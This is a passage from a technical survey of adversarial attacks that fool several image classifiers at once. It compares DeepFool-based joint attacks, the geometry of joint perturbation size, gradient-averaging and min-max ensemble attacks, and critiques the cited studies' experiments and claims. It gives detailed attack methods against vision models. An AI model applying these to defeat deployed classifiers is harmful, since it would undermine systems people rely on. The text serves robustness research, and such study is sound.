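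The second reason applies less often than it might seem. If the $w_i$ are linearly independent, some step satisfies every linearized constraint, whatever the distances. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so six directions would normally be independent. The constraints can still conflict if two directions are exactly opposite, or if the attacker must also keep pixel values within their limits.

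An exact solver would therefore be a reasonable fourth method to test, although the final perturbation might still not be the shortest.

### Conflicting models and the number of iterations

MAX is slow when a step toward one model's boundary moves the image away from another's. Suppose $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$, with both distances equal to 1. The step (1, 0) reaches A's boundary but increases the distance to B's from 1 to 1.6. The next step reaches B's boundary but leaves the image 0.96 from A's, and each later step multiplies the remaining gap by 0.6. MAX takes 11 steps to bring the gap below 0.01 and AVG takes eight, while PINV reaches the solution, (1, 2), in one.

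The tests on ImageNet classifiers showed a similar order. Megyeri and colleagues used three small networks designed for mobile devices, three versions of DenseNet that differ in size, and all six together. They drew 100 images from the training set and kept those that every model in a set labelled correctly, which left between 52 and 74. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to make all the models agree on a wrong label, with $\eta = 10$:

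| Model set | MAX | AVG | PINV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mobile networks | 25.9 | 16.9 | 14.9 |
| Three DenseNets | 25.9 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| All six | 57.9 | 26.9 | 24.6 |

Attacking one of these models alone, with the same step limit, took 6.5 to 9.2 iterations. Megyeri and colleagues conclude that the number of iterations seems to be proportional to the number of models. That fits MAX, which deals with one model at a time, but for AVG and PINV, going from three models to six increased the number of iterations by only 60% to 70%.

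In exchange for its speed, PINV produced the largest perturbations on the mobile networks, though the difference between methods was small.

### The step-size cap

The limit $\eta$ in line 5 keeps the attack from overshooting when the linear approximation is poor, because the image moves only a short way before the attack computes a new gradient.

In the earlier example of a circular boundary of radius 0.5, DeepFool overshot from (0.25, 0). With each step capped at 0.1, the image moves to 0.35, then 0.45, then about 0.503, just past the boundary. The perturbation is 0.253 long instead of 0.375, but finding it requires two more gradient computations.

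With one model and no cap, the algorithm is equivalent to targeted or untargeted DeepFool, so Megyeri and colleagues could test the cap separately. They capped each step's L2 length at 5, 10 or 20, for pixel values between 0 and 255. A step of length 10, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each value by 0.026. Smaller caps gave smaller perturbations on all six networks but needed more iterations. The improvement was largest on the mobile network NASNetMobile, so uncapped DeepFool had overestimated that network's robustness more than the others'. The same trade-off appeared when they attacked the three mobile networks together, and they chose a cap of 10 for the remaining experiments.

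The cap gives DeepFool the shorter early steps that Polyak and Tremba favor in their analysis of Newton's method. But a fixed cap has to suit the dataset and the pixel scale. For example, a cap of 10 would hardly ever shorten a step if pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. Megyeri and colleagues suggest that adjusting the cap during the attack might work better.

### Easy and hard target patterns

To see whether a joint attack could fail, Megyeri and colleagues designed three demands they expected to be difficult and an easier one for comparison.

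- **Random:** each model gets its own randomly chosen wrong label.
- **Reverse:** every model must give the label that the set as a whole considers least plausible.
- **Diverse:** each model gets one of the ten least plausible labels, chosen so that the models' directions conflict as much as possible.
- **Consistent:** all models must agree on any one of the ten most plausible wrong labels.

They measured a label's plausibility by the geometric mean of its ranks across the models, with each model's predicted label ranked 0. A label ranked 1, 2 and 4 by three models scores $(1 \times 2 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2$. A label that any model currently predicts scores 0, whatever its rank in the other models. The consistent attack updates the ranking at every iteration, so once one model predicts a wrong label, that label moves to the top of the list for all of them.

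For the diverse pattern, the attack computed each model's direction toward each of the ten labels, then searched every assignment of labels to models for the lowest average cosine between directions. With six models there are a million assignments. Models can share a label, since only their directions have to differ. For a picture of an abacus, the target label was "soft-coated wheaten terrier" for two of the three mobile networks and "apron" for the third.

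Every attack succeeded for all four demands, three model sets and three approximations. The demanding patterns needed many more iterations, sometimes several hundred. Megyeri and colleagues were surprised that the diverse pattern wasn't consistently harder than the reverse one. However, they chose its directions at the original image, and the gradients may change considerably over hundreds of steps.

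Each iteration takes $2 \times m \times |P|$ passes through a network, where $|P|$ is the number of patterns, because every model needs a forward and a backward pass for every pattern. The consistent attack on six models has ten patterns, so it takes 120 passes per iteration, or about 2,950 in total with PINV and 6,950 with MAX. A single hard pattern takes only 12 passes per iteration, but 500 iterations would still take 6,000. Running each model forward once per iteration and reusing its scores for all ten patterns would cut the 120 passes to 66.

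Listing every pattern is impractical when the attacker accepts any combination of wrong labels. Six ImageNet models have almost $10^{18}$ such combinations. The attacker can search only the ten consistent patterns instead, but this excludes every solution in which the models make different mistakes, and some of those may be closer to the image.

### Several labels in one model

PINV comes from an earlier attack on multi-label classifiers. A multi-label classifier is a single network that gives a separate yes or no for each label, so it can report both a person and a sheep in the same photograph. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker name the labels to flip and the labels to keep. Each named label gives one linear constraint, as each model does in a model set. The paper's multi-label DeepFool solves all the constraints as equalities with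 the pseudo-inverse, and repeats this up to 20 times. Because the procedure may not converge, it keeps the perturbation that satisfies the most constraints, or the smallest of these if several are tied.

Multi-label DeepFool performed poorly when Song and colleagues tested it on a network trained to recognize 20 kinds of object. The attack had to flip two labels per image and keep the other 18. It failed to flip 71% of the chosen labels on one dataset and 88% on another. A multi-label version of the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on only 5% and 2%, with perturbations less than a quarter as large. Song and colleagues attribute DeepFool's failures to the difficulty of satisfying many linear constraints at once.

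The equalities probably explain much of it. If a label is already correct by a wide margin, an equality needlessly moves it to its threshold. Suppose flipping one label requires $r_1 \ge 1$, and another keeps its value as long as $r_2 \le 5$. The perturbation (1, 0) is enough, but solving both as equalities gives (1, 5), which is about five times as long. In the experiment, 18 of the 20 constraints were unnecessary in this way. Megyeri and colleagues' version of PINV avoids this problem by leaving out constraints that already hold.

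Song and colleagues also linearized the network's probabilities instead of its logits, which makes the estimated distances too long when the network is confident.

Megyeri and colleagues expected a set of models to be harder to attack than a multi-label classifier. A photograph can easily contain both a person and a sheep, but an image that one model must label a bison and another a balloon has to lie where two unrelated classes overlap.

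### EnsembleFool

*EnsembleFool* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) builds on a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum rather than on DeepFool, despite its name. It is a fixed-budget attack, with ten steps and an L-infinity limit of 16/255. It doesn't estimate distances or let the attacker choose a label for each model.

At every step, EnsembleFool combines the models' logits into a weighted average and follows the gradient of the resulting loss. One version gives a weight of 1 to models it has already fooled and 4 to the others. Another weights each model by the probability it assigns to the correct label, so a model with a probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. MAX also concentrates on the model that is hardest to fool, but it measures difficulty by distance instead of confidence.

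Peng and colleagues mainly wanted their images to transfer to models the attacker doesn't know. They used six ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained, making the images with five at a time and testing them on the sixth. Basing the weights on probabilities, rather than keeping them equal, raised the success rate on the sixth network by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points.

When the attack used all six networks, it fooled each of them on at least 99.2% of the images. Peng and colleagues count successes separately for each network, but the six failure rates add up to 2.6%, so at least 97.4% of the images must have fooled all six.

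## How much larger must a perturbation be to fool several models?

A perturbation that fools several models is usually larger than one that fools a single model, but in most published experiments it is still too small for a person to notice. The increase in size depends mainly on how closely the models' shortest paths to a wrong label match in direction.

### What geometry predicts

The joint minimum is at least the largest of the single-model minimums. How far it rises above that depends on the directions.

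Take two linear models whose boundaries both lie at distance $d$ from the image. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the unit vectors that point straight at the boundaries, and let $t$ be the angle between them. A perturbation $r$ that reaches both boundaries satisfies $w_A \cdot r \ge d$ and $w_B \cdot r \ge d$, and adding the two conditions gives $(w_A + w_B) \cdot r \ge 2d$. The vector $w_A + w_B$ has length $2\cos(t/2)$, so $r$ can't be shorter than

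$$\frac{d}{\cos(t/2)}$$

A perturbation of exactly this length, midway between the two directions, reaches both boundaries.

| Cosine of the angle | Angle | Joint minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | d |
| 0.6 | 53° | 1.12d |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41d |
| −0.6 | 127° | 2.24d |
| −1 | 180° | no solution |

When the directions are opposite, every move toward one boundary is a move away from the other.

The same argument works for $m$ models at equal distances if every pair of directions has the same cosine $c \ge 0$. The joint minimum is then

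$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,c}}$$

For mutually perpendicular directions this is $d\sqrt m$, or 1.73d for three models, 2.45d for six and 2.83d for eight. When there are many models, even a little agreement between them makes the required perturbation much smaller. With $c = 0.25$, fooling six models takes only 1.63d, and fooling any number takes at most 2d.

The extra perturbation needed is smaller when the models' boundaries are at unequal distances. If two perpendicular boundaries are at distances 3 and 1, the smallest perturbation that reaches both has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, only 5% more than the 3 needed for the harder model alone.

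These formulas assume flat boundaries, L2 distances, no limits on pixel values and a single boundary for each model. A model with many classes has many boundaries, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label can choose boundaries that lie in similar directions, so applying the formulas to the nearest boundaries gives an upper limit on the joint minimum. If the boundaries are curved, the joint minimum may be smaller or larger than the formulas predict.

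Even when the classifiers are linear, fooling all of them at once can take a larger perturbation than fooling any one of them alone. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* states that if the budget exceeds the largest margin, some perturbation fools all the models. This is wrong if "margin" has its usual meaning of the distance to one model's boundary. With two perpendicular boundaries, each at distance 1 from the input, a budget of 1.2 exceeds both margins but falls short of the 1.41 needed to reach both boundaries at once.

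Requiring an attack to fool model A while model B stays correct often doesn't increase the size of the perturbation. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the distances from the image to the two models' decision boundaries, and let $t$ be the angle between the shortest perturbations that reach them. A's shortest perturbation moves the image $d_A \cos t$ toward B's boundary, so B stays correct as long as this is less than $d_B$. If the two distances are equal, B stays correct unless the two directions are identical.

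Fooling a target model without fooling a similar protected model is difficult when the target is more robust. Let models A and B have weight vectors $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0.8, 0.6)$, with A's boundary at distance 2 from the input and B's at distance 1. The shortest perturbation that fools A, (2, 0), also fools B. To spare B, the attacker needs (2, −1), which has length 2.24, so fooling both models takes a smaller perturbation than fooling A alone.

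### Small networks

*Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples* (Megyeri et al.) tested attacks on sets of eight small networks, using 7,860 to 9,443 images for each MNIST set and 4,335 for the CIFAR-10 set. Nearly every attack succeeded, whether it targeted all eight networks or only one.

Perturbation size here is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The averages appear only in plots, so the ranges below are approximate.

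| Model set | DeepFool on one model | Joint attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 hidden units | 0.01–0.07 | 0.01–0.09 |
| MNIST, 100 hidden units | 0.01–0.05 | 0.02–0.06 |
| MNIST, 1,000 hidden units | 0.03–0.05 | 0.03–0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004–0.006 | 0.005–0.014 |

Megyeri and colleagues report that the joint perturbations are very similar in size to the single-model ones. They hadn't expected this, because they thought it would be hard to fool one of eight closely related models without fooling the others. The geometry makes the result less surprising, since the perturbation has to be larger only if the smallest one that fools the target model would also cross another model's decision boundary.

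The attack on all eight CIFAR-10 networks needed the largest perturbations in that set. They averaged about 0.014, more than twice the distance for the most robust single network, so "very similar" is too generous. In plain L2 terms, the two figures are about 0.78 and 0.33, above and below the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. If the directions that fool each network were perpendicular, the measured single-model distances would combine to between 0.011 and 0.017. The observed average falls in that range, so these directions may have had little in common. For the MNIST networks with 1,000 hidden units, perpendicular directions would give at least 0.085, but the attacks needed no more than about 0.06, which suggests that those networks' directions agreed much better.

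However, both columns are upper bounds, and they come from different attacks. If DeepFool overestimated the single-model distances by a larger factor than the joint attack overestimated the joint ones, the true ratio is larger than the measured one. The reverse is just as possible, and would make the true ratio smaller.

Khan and colleagues attacked four MNIST networks and found that the average perturbation, measured as the sum of absolute pixel changes, became smaller as they attacked more of the networks and protected fewer. They argue that the smallest perturbation that works must grow with the number of networks attacked, and suggest that their search was far from optimal. The search may have been, but their argument holds only if the other networks may give any label. When the attacker has to protect those networks, fooling more models can take a smaller perturbation, as in the example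 with A and B.

For linear models, an exact solver removes the doubt about whether the search missed a better perturbation. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* used five linear classifiers of the digits 0, 1 and 2, each trained with a different random 75% of the pixels blanked out, so they relied on largely different pixels. For 70% of 100 test images, some perturbation within an L2 budget of 1.3 fooled all five classifiers, and no such perturbation existed for the other 30%. Raising the budget to 1.57 increased the share to about 83%. Perturbations made for a single classifier fooled all five on only 1% of the images, even with a budget of 40.

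### ImageNet networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, Megyeri and colleagues' joint attacks on ImageNet networks succeeded for all four kinds of demand. With steps capped at length 10, the average root-mean-square change was about 0.25 to 1.75 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale, so the largest average was about 0.7% of the scale. Attacks on single networks needed about 0.08 to 0.20 levels. Making the networks agree on a plausible label took the smallest joint perturbations, and attacking all six networks took larger ones than attacking three.

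Dividing the joint sizes by the single-model sizes would exaggerate how much larger a perturbation must be to fool several models. The single-model attacks accepted any wrong label, but three of the four joint goals specified a label for each network, which usually takes a longer perturbation even with one model. A fair comparison would use the distance at which each network alone gives its assigned label, which Megyeri and colleagues don't report. The goal of making the networks agree on any one of ten plausible labels comes closest to a fair test, although it is still stricter than accepting any mistake from each network.

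A separate experiment gives sizes of the same order of magnitude. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* attacked five ImageNet networks (two ResNets, two VGGs and a DenseNet) on 100 validation images, with an L2 budget of 0.8 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.53 brightness levels. A single perturbation computed from all five networks fooled all of them on 64% of the images. The best perturbation computed from one network did so on only 1%.

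The evidence from *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets* is thin in other respects. The study used only 52 to 74 training images per set. With no failures in 52 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.6% at the 95% confidence level. The study measured only L2 distances. Its approximate methods give upper bounds on the joint minimum, and it did not use an exact solver or a slower reference attack to check how tight those bounds were.

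### Why the mixed set was harder

The mobile networks have different architectures but similar numbers of parameters, while the DenseNets share an architecture and differ in size. Megyeri and colleagues found that the mobile set needed somewhat larger perturbations, and wrote that they had expected the opposite. They reasoned that regions for unrelated classes would hardly overlap in similar models, so it would be hard to find an image that must get different labels from them. In their introduction, however, they also wrote that they expected diverse sets to be harder to attack.

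Similarity between models can make the joint perturbation smaller or larger, depending on which labels the models must output. If two similar models must output the same wrong label, the perturbations that fool each one point in similar directions, so a small joint perturbation is enough. If one must output "bison" and the other "balloon", the directions conflict, and if the models are identical, no perturbation works because they always output the same label.

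Other evidence makes it plausible that the mobile networks' directions agreed less. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures by how well adversarial examples made for one model worked on another. Changing the architecture affected this similarity more than changing the initial weights or the training settings. The DenseNets' size should also have made their set harder to fool, because larger networks tended to need larger perturbations when attacked alone.

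But the choice of images may account for some of the difference. Megyeri and colleagues started with the same 100 images for both sets of networks, but tested each set only on the images that all its networks classified correctly. That left 53 images for the mobile networks and 74 for the more accurate DenseNets, with 52 in common. At least one mobile network misclassified each of the other 22 DenseNet images, so these are probably closer to the DenseNets' boundaries as well, which would lower the DenseNets' average. Comparing the two sets on the 52 shared images would remove this bias.

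### What gradients can predict

If the gradients at the original image pointed reliably toward the decision boundaries, one could estimate the smallest perturbation that fools every model from the angles between the models' gradients. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) measured these angles for five ImageNet networks and found them close to 90° for most images. If the gradients were exactly perpendicular and the boundaries were flat and equally far from the image, fooling all five networks would take a perturbation $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, times as large as fooling one.

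In the experiment, moving each test image along VGG-16's gradient eventually fooled ResNet-152 too, although the hardest image needed a root-mean-square change of about 81 brightness levels. This could not have happened if the two networks' gradients were exactly perpendicular and their boundaries flat. The boundaries of all five networks also nearly coincided in a two-dimensional slice through the input space around one image.

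Large perturbations along one network's gradient may fool another network because its boundary curves toward the image's path, or because the cosine between the two networks' gradients is small but positive. With a cosine of 0.01, a flat boundary 0.2 levels away would be 20 levels away along the other network's gradient. Such a small cosine would hardly shorten the smallest perturbation that fools both networks, so success along one network's gradient is weak evidence of how large that perturbation must be.

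### Adversarially trained models

Megyeri and colleagues used no adversarially trained networks in their two studies, and Megyeri's 2023 thesis repeats both studies without adding any. No one appears to have since measured the smallest joint perturbation for modern adversarially trained networks. The available evidence concerns older defenses, other norms or the alignment of models.

The closest answer comes from an early MNIST experiment in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues moved images along a direction that fooled an undefended network and recorded where the decision boundaries of two networks lay. The first network's boundary was at an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the original image. Along the same line, the second network's boundary was on average 0.32 away from the first, or 0.63 if the second network was adversarially trained.

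Adding the gap to the first distance gives a total of 1.96, or 2.27 with the defended network. Fooling both networks along that line therefore took a perturbation at most about 20% larger than fooling the first alone, or 38% larger with the defended network. The true joint minimum could be smaller, because the direction was chosen for only one of the networks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such early defenses mainly masked the gradients and left the boundary roughly where it was. The defended network was therefore probably not very robust, and the increase may not stay this small with stronger defenses.

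Proofs can give lower bounds on the perturbation needed to fool several models, which attacks can't. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) looked for MNIST images on which no perturbation with an L-infinity norm of at most 0.1 could make all the models predict the same wrong digit. If every model scores the same wrong digit above the right one, so does the average of their scores. Proving that the averaged model resists attack therefore rules out a shared mistake, but not different mistakes by different models on the same image.

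Each model was trained to resist attacks on certain digits. With ten such models, robustness was proved for 85.6% of test images, compared with 72.7% for one model trained on all the digits. But at least one of the ten was provably robust on its own for 85.4% of the images. Across five model sets, the averaging method added only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points to the share covered by individual models. Nearly all of the guaranteed joint robustness therefore came from the most robust model for each image, and the proofs give little evidence that the joint minimum was much larger than the largest single-model minimum. They also concern only one fixed perturbation budget, so they don't show where the joint minimum lies.

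Two papers give reason to expect a small ratio between joint and single-model distances for modern robust networks, even though both distances would be larger than for ordinary networks. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that gradients of ordinary networks hardly align, while adversarially trained networks with different architectures give more consistent perturbations. Its analysis assumes that the cosine between robust models' gradients always exceeds some positive constant. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared which input changes leave the internal representations of CIFAR-10 networks unchanged, and found that adversarial training made ResNets and VGGs much more alike in this respect.

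If every pair of directions had a cosine of at least 0.25 and the boundaries were flat, the joint minimum would be at most twice the single-model distance for any number of equally robust models. This bound applies when the attacker wants every model to give the same wrong label. If the attacker wanted different labels, the directions could conflict, and close agreement between the models would then make the attack harder.

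## How do loss-based attacks combine gradients from several models?

A more common way to attack several models is to merge their outputs into one loss and run an ordinary fixed-budget attack on it. The attacker follows the gradient of the combined loss for a set number of steps and then checks which models the image fools. This is simple and works with any gradient-based attack, but the combined gradient may point in a direction that fools only some of the models.

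### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

Dong, Liao and colleagues compare three ways of merging models in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). Let $f_i$ be model $i$'s logits, $P_i$ the probability it gives the correct label $y$, and $a_i$ its weight. The weights add up to 1 and are usually equal. The attacker tries to increase one of these losses:

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_i a_i P_i$$

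$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i a_i f_i\Big)_y$$

$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_i a_i \log P_i$$

With one model the three are identical. With several, they lead to different gradients, which are easiest to compare when there are only two classes. Let $g_i$ be the correct label's score minus the other label's score in model $i$. Each combined loss then has a gradient of the form

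$$\nabla J = -\sum_i a_i\, c_i\, \nabla g_i$$

and only the factor $c_i$ differs. It is $1 - P_i$ for averaged losses and proportional to $P_i(1 - P_i)$ for averaged probabilities. For averaged logits, it is the same for every model. The table gives the factors without the parts that all models share:

| State of the model | Losses | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently correct (gap 5) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |
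| Undecided (gap 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Confidently wrong (gap −5) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |

When an attacker averages losses, a thoroughly fooled model has about 150 times the influence of one that is still confidently correct, if their gap gradients have the same length. Averaging probabilities gives undecided models the most influence. With averaged logits, a model's influence doesn't depend on whether it is already fooled.

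Dong and colleagues tested all three on four ImageNet networks with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They attacked three networks at a time and tried the images on the fourth. I-FGSM repeats the FGSM step ten times. MI-FGSM, the attack they introduced, adds momentum: it divides each new gradient by its L1 size, adds it to a running total of earlier gradients, and uses the sign of the total. These are the success rates, averaged over the four choices of held-out network:

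| Averaged quantity | I-FGSM, known models | I-FGSM, held-out model | MI-FGSM, known models | MI-FGSM, held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 99.7% | 57.8% | 99.6% | 78.8% |
| Probabilities | 96.9% | 50.8% | 98.0% | 75.4% |
| Losses | 95.5% | 49.8% | 97.3% | 72.6% |

Averaging logits worked best in nearly every comparison. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the more detailed information in the logits. Judging by the factors, another reason may be that the other two averages give almost no weight to a model that is still confidently correct.

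### How an average can mislead

Suppose two models, A and B, have the gaps

$$g_A = 2 - 10\,r_1, \qquad g_B = 1 - r_2$$

and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1.2. A's boundary is 0.2 away and B's is 1 away. The smallest perturbation that fools both is (0.2, 1), with length 1.02, so the budget is large enough.

Averaging the logits doesn't find a perturbation that fools both models, because A's gradient is ten times as long as B's and the combined gradient points almost entirely along the first pixel. The best perturbation for the averaged logits is about (1.19, 0.12), which lowers A's gap to −9.9 but leaves B's at 0.88. The average gap is −4.5, so the merged model is wrong, but B is still correct. Averaging the losses gives about (1.20, 0.03), which lowers B's gap even less. Averaging the probabilities happens to work here, because A contributes less to the gradient once it is confidently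 wrong. This gives about (0.62, 1.03), which just fools B.

Gradients can also oppose each other. Suppose the directions that lower the two gaps fastest are (1, 0) for A and (−0.6, 0.8) for B. Their average, (0.2, 0.4), still lowers both gaps but is less than half as long as either gradient. If the directions were exactly opposite, the average would be zero. If A's gradient were ten times as long, (10, 0), the sum would be (9.4, 0.8), and a step in that direction would widen B's gap in favor of the correct label.

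Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that such conflicts get worse as the number of models grows. They ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on up to 30 networks and saw the averaged gradient shrink toward zero. They suspect that ordinary networks' gradients point in roughly random directions. If the directions were random, the average of 30 equally long gradients would be about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 18%, as long as each one.

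MI-FGSM changes each pixel by a fixed amount however long the gradient is, so a short gradient doesn't by itself stop it. But when large contributions from different models cancel, the small remainder determines the sign of each pixel's change. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's success rate still rose as they added models, so their description of the result as complete stagnation is too strong.

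### Min-max weighting

One remedy is to change the weights during the attack so that the most resistant model counts for more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, pose the problem as

$$\min_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon}\ \max_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^m a_i F_i(r) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^m \Big(a_i - \frac1m\Big)^2$$

where $F_i$ is a loss that is large while model $i$ resists. Without the second term, the maximum would put all the weight on the model with the largest loss. The attack might then jump back and forth between models, so the second term pulls the weights toward equality. A very large $\gamma$ brings back the plain average.

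Suppose A's loss is 0 and B's is 0.9. With $\gamma = 3$ the best weights are 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ they are 0 and 1.

Each iteration has two parts. The attacker first takes a gradient step on the weighted loss and shrinks the perturbation to fit the budget. The attacker then increases the weights of models with large losses and adjusts all the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1. Only the first part needs gradients from the networks, so an iteration costs about as much as one with equal weights. (Wang and colleagues call the method APGD, but it is unrelated to the APGD in AutoAttack.)

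In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0$ and the score gaps as losses, the solution is about (0.22, 1.18), where both gaps are −0.18. A's weight at that point is only about 0.02, which offsets its longer gradient.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four MNIST networks. The table gives the share of images on which one perturbation fooled all four:

| Norm and budget | Equal weights | Min-max weights |
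|---|---|---|
| L0, 30 | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| L1, 20 | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| L2, 3.0 | 69.1% | 95.3% |
| L-infinity, 0.2 | 48.17% | 90.16% |

In the L-infinity test with equal weights, two of the networks were almost always wrong, while the other two still classified 41% and 35% of the perturbed images correctly. Min-max weighting reduced those figures to 7% and 6%, while accuracy on the two networks that were easier to fool rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points. The weight on one of the harder-to-fool networks grew rapidly at first, peaked at 0.45, and fell to 0.3 once the attack had made progress against that network.

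The benefit was largest at moderate budgets, between 0.15 and 0.25 on MNIST and between 0.03 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, because neither method can fool every model with a very small budget and both can with a very large one. Relative to equal weights, the joint success rate rose by an average of 41% on MNIST and 17% on CIFAR-10.

Focusing on the hardest case can reduce average success. Wang and colleagues also used the method to find one perturbation for each group of five images on a single network. On an MNIST LeNet, the share of groups in which the perturbation fooled the network on all five images rose from 19% to 26%, but the share of individual images it fooled the network on fell from 52% to 43%.

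Their convergence theorem assumes that the losses' gradients change at a limited rate. It guarantees that the method approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. The method may therefore miss a perturbation that fools every model, even if one exists.

### Multiplicative weights

In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer treat the attack as a game. One player chooses a model and the other chooses a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker wins if the chosen model misclassifies the image. Both may choose at random, so the attacker looks for a probability distribution $q$ over perturbations that solves

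$$\max_q\ \min_i\ \Pr_{r \sim q}\big[k_i(x + r) \neq y\big]$$

An attacker can choose among perturbations at random, with probabilities that maximize the chance of fooling whichever model is hardest to fool. Randomness matters when no single perturbation within the budget fools every model. If one perturbation fools only model A and another fools only model B, choosing between them with equal probability fools each model half the time.

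The method of multiplicative weights finds an approximate solution:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the best perturbation against the models with their current weights.
3. Multiply the weight of each fooled model by $1 - \beta$, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds. The attack chooses one of the $T$ perturbations at random.

Perdomo and Singer used 30 rounds and five models, so their formula gives $\beta \approx 0.23$. If the first perturbation fools four of the five models, the fifth model's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the other four weights each fall to 0.19.

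Line 2 is the hard part. For neural networks, Perdomo and Singer run projected gradient descent on a weighted sum of the models' losses, each of which is zero when its model is wrong. A fooled model therefore has no effect on the search unless a later step makes it correct again. In the example with A and B, small steps on the simplest such loss, $\max(g_i, 0)$, first fool A and then change only the second pixel until they reach about (0.2, 1).

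The table compares the attack with others on their five ImageNet networks, again with an L2 budget of 0.8. The last column takes the most accurate network for each image and averages its accuracy over the images:

| Attack | Mean accuracy of the networks | Accuracy of the most accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Best perturbation from one network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Averaged logits, MI-FGSM | 26.2% | 55% |
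| Loss that drops to zero, one round | 16.2% | 36% |
| Multiplicative weights, 30 rounds | 15.1% | 24.2% |

For an attack that returns one perturbation, the last column is the share of images on which at least one network remained correct. Averaging logits fooled all five networks on 45% of the images, compared with 64% for a single round of the new attack. The final figure of 24.2% comes from a random choice among 30 perturbations, so it doesn't imply that any one of them fooled all five networks on 75.8% of the images.

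The comparison between the second and third attacks isn't quite even, because the new attack took 40 gradient steps while MI-FGSM's standard setting was five. However, Perdomo and Singer also tried nearby settings and reported the best results.

In their results on the five linear MNIST classifiers, the attack's strength depended heavily on the solver used in line 2. Multiplicative weights reduced the accuracy of the most accurate classifier to 16.8% with an exact solver but only to 52% with gradient descent, barely better than the 55% from averaging. Averaging needed an L2 budget of 2.1 to match the exact attack, about a third more than the 1.57 that the best single perturbation needed.

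### Shared directions and conflicting gradients

Recent methods work on the gradients themselves, mainly to make images that transfer to unseen models. HEAT, from Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, looks for directions that the models' gradients share:

1. Compute every model's gradient and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
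2. Find the matrix's singular vectors, and keep the fewest whose singular values make up 70% of the total.
3. Multiply each of these vectors by its singular value, add them up, and take a trial step in the resulting direction.
4. Compute new gradients at the trial image, and use a weighted sum of them for the real step.

Each weight in line 4 is the product of two numbers. The first is meant to favor models whose own adversarial examples also work on the other models. The second depends on the model's loss at the trial image and on how similar its gradient is to those of the other models. According to the text, greater similarity should increase a model's influence, but the printed formula uses the reciprocal of similarity, so greater similarity reduces it.

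Singular vectors do not always give a shared direction. For two gradients of equal length that point in roughly the same direction, the leading vector lies midway between them, as intended. If the angle between them is more than 90°, the leading vector lies along their difference, so moving along it helps the attack on one model and hurts the attack on the other. Long gradients can also dominate. In the example with A and B, the singular values of the gap gradients are 10 and 1, so the 70% rule keeps only A's direction. Singular vectors also have no definite sign, and the published formulas include no rule for choosing between a direction and its opposite.

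Even so, HEAT did well in experiments. Ma and colleagues made images with two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, then tested them on eight unseen networks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They compared HEAT with SVRE, which reduces the variance of the gradients, and AdaEA, which adapts how it combines the models. The table gives average success rates on the unseen networks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
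|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 13.0% | 53.3% | 18.4% |
| SVRE | 23.8% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| AdaEA | 32.3% | 60.7% | 38.3% |
| HEAT | 40.3% | 61.6% | 44.1% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the trial step to equal weighting raised the success rate from 13.0% to 31.7%, and the weights added another 8.6 points. No test used a trial step along the plain average, so it isn't clear how much the singular vectors contribute. HEAT also computes two gradients per model at every step, twice as many as equal weighting. With momentum, its lead over SVRE on CIFAR-10 shrank to 2.6 points (63.1% against 60.5%).

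Another approach removes the part of each gradient that works against another model. In the earlier example, A's direction (10, 0) conflicts with B's direction (−0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of A's direction that opposes B leaves (6.4, 4.8), and removing the part of B's direction that opposes A leaves (0, 0.8). Their sum, (6.4, 5.6), helps the attack on both models, whereas the original sum helped the attack on A but hurt the attack on B.

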